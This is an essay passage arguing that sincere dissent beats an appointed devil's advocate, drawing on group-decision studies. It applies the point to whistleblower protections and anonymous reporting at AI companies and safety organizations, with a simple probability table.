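An organization that lacks disagreement can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred view whether or not they believe the objections. In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on this technique and found that it led to better decisions than relying on unchallenged expert advice.

Sincere dissent seems to work better than an appointed devil's advocate. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking than several kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to hold the assigned view. In a related study, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and others reported a similar contrast in 2002, in an experiment with about 200 employees and managers. Groups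 with real disagreement were better at seeking out information that challenged their preferred choice than groups with an appointed critic.

One reason may be that an appointed critic has to object whether or not they are convinced, so the objection is no evidence in itself. The critic's arguments may still be good, but listeners have to judge them without knowing whether a colleague found them convincing. These were short experiments on ordinary decisions, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to an AI company or a safety nonprofit. But they suggest that a group worried about its agreement should recruit someone who disagrees, as the *International AI Safety Report* did with Narayanan and Kapoor, before assigning the role to someone who doesn't.

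Sincere dissenters usually lose more by speaking out, as Jacob Coxon did when he gave up his job at Anthropic. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to create ways to report those risks anonymously. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

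Protecting employees who raise concerns makes warnings more common and silence more informative. Suppose that 20 employees would know if their company's AI were dangerous, and that an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that it is. For simplicity, assume that nobody raises a false alarm and that each employee decides independently whether to speak up.

| | Without protection | With protection |
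|---|---|---|
| Chance that each employee would speak up about a real danger | 2% | 15% |
| Chance that at least one would | 33% | 96% |
| Outsider's belief in the danger if nobody speaks | 6.9% | 0.4% |

People who think AI companies are safe have as much reason to want protections for disagreement as people who fear those companies. In practice, employees watch one another. Anonymous warnings are also harder to judge, because nobody can check the sender's expertise or motives.

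Whistleblower rules also protect only one kind of dissent. They cover an engineer who thinks an AI system is more dangerous than the company admits, but offer little to an employee of a safety organization who has come to think the danger is exaggerated. That employee has no wrongdoing to report and may still lose friends, influence or the next grant by disagreeing. Safety organizations and AI companies could reduce the pressure on dissenters by running regular anonymous staff surveys and publishing the full range of answers.
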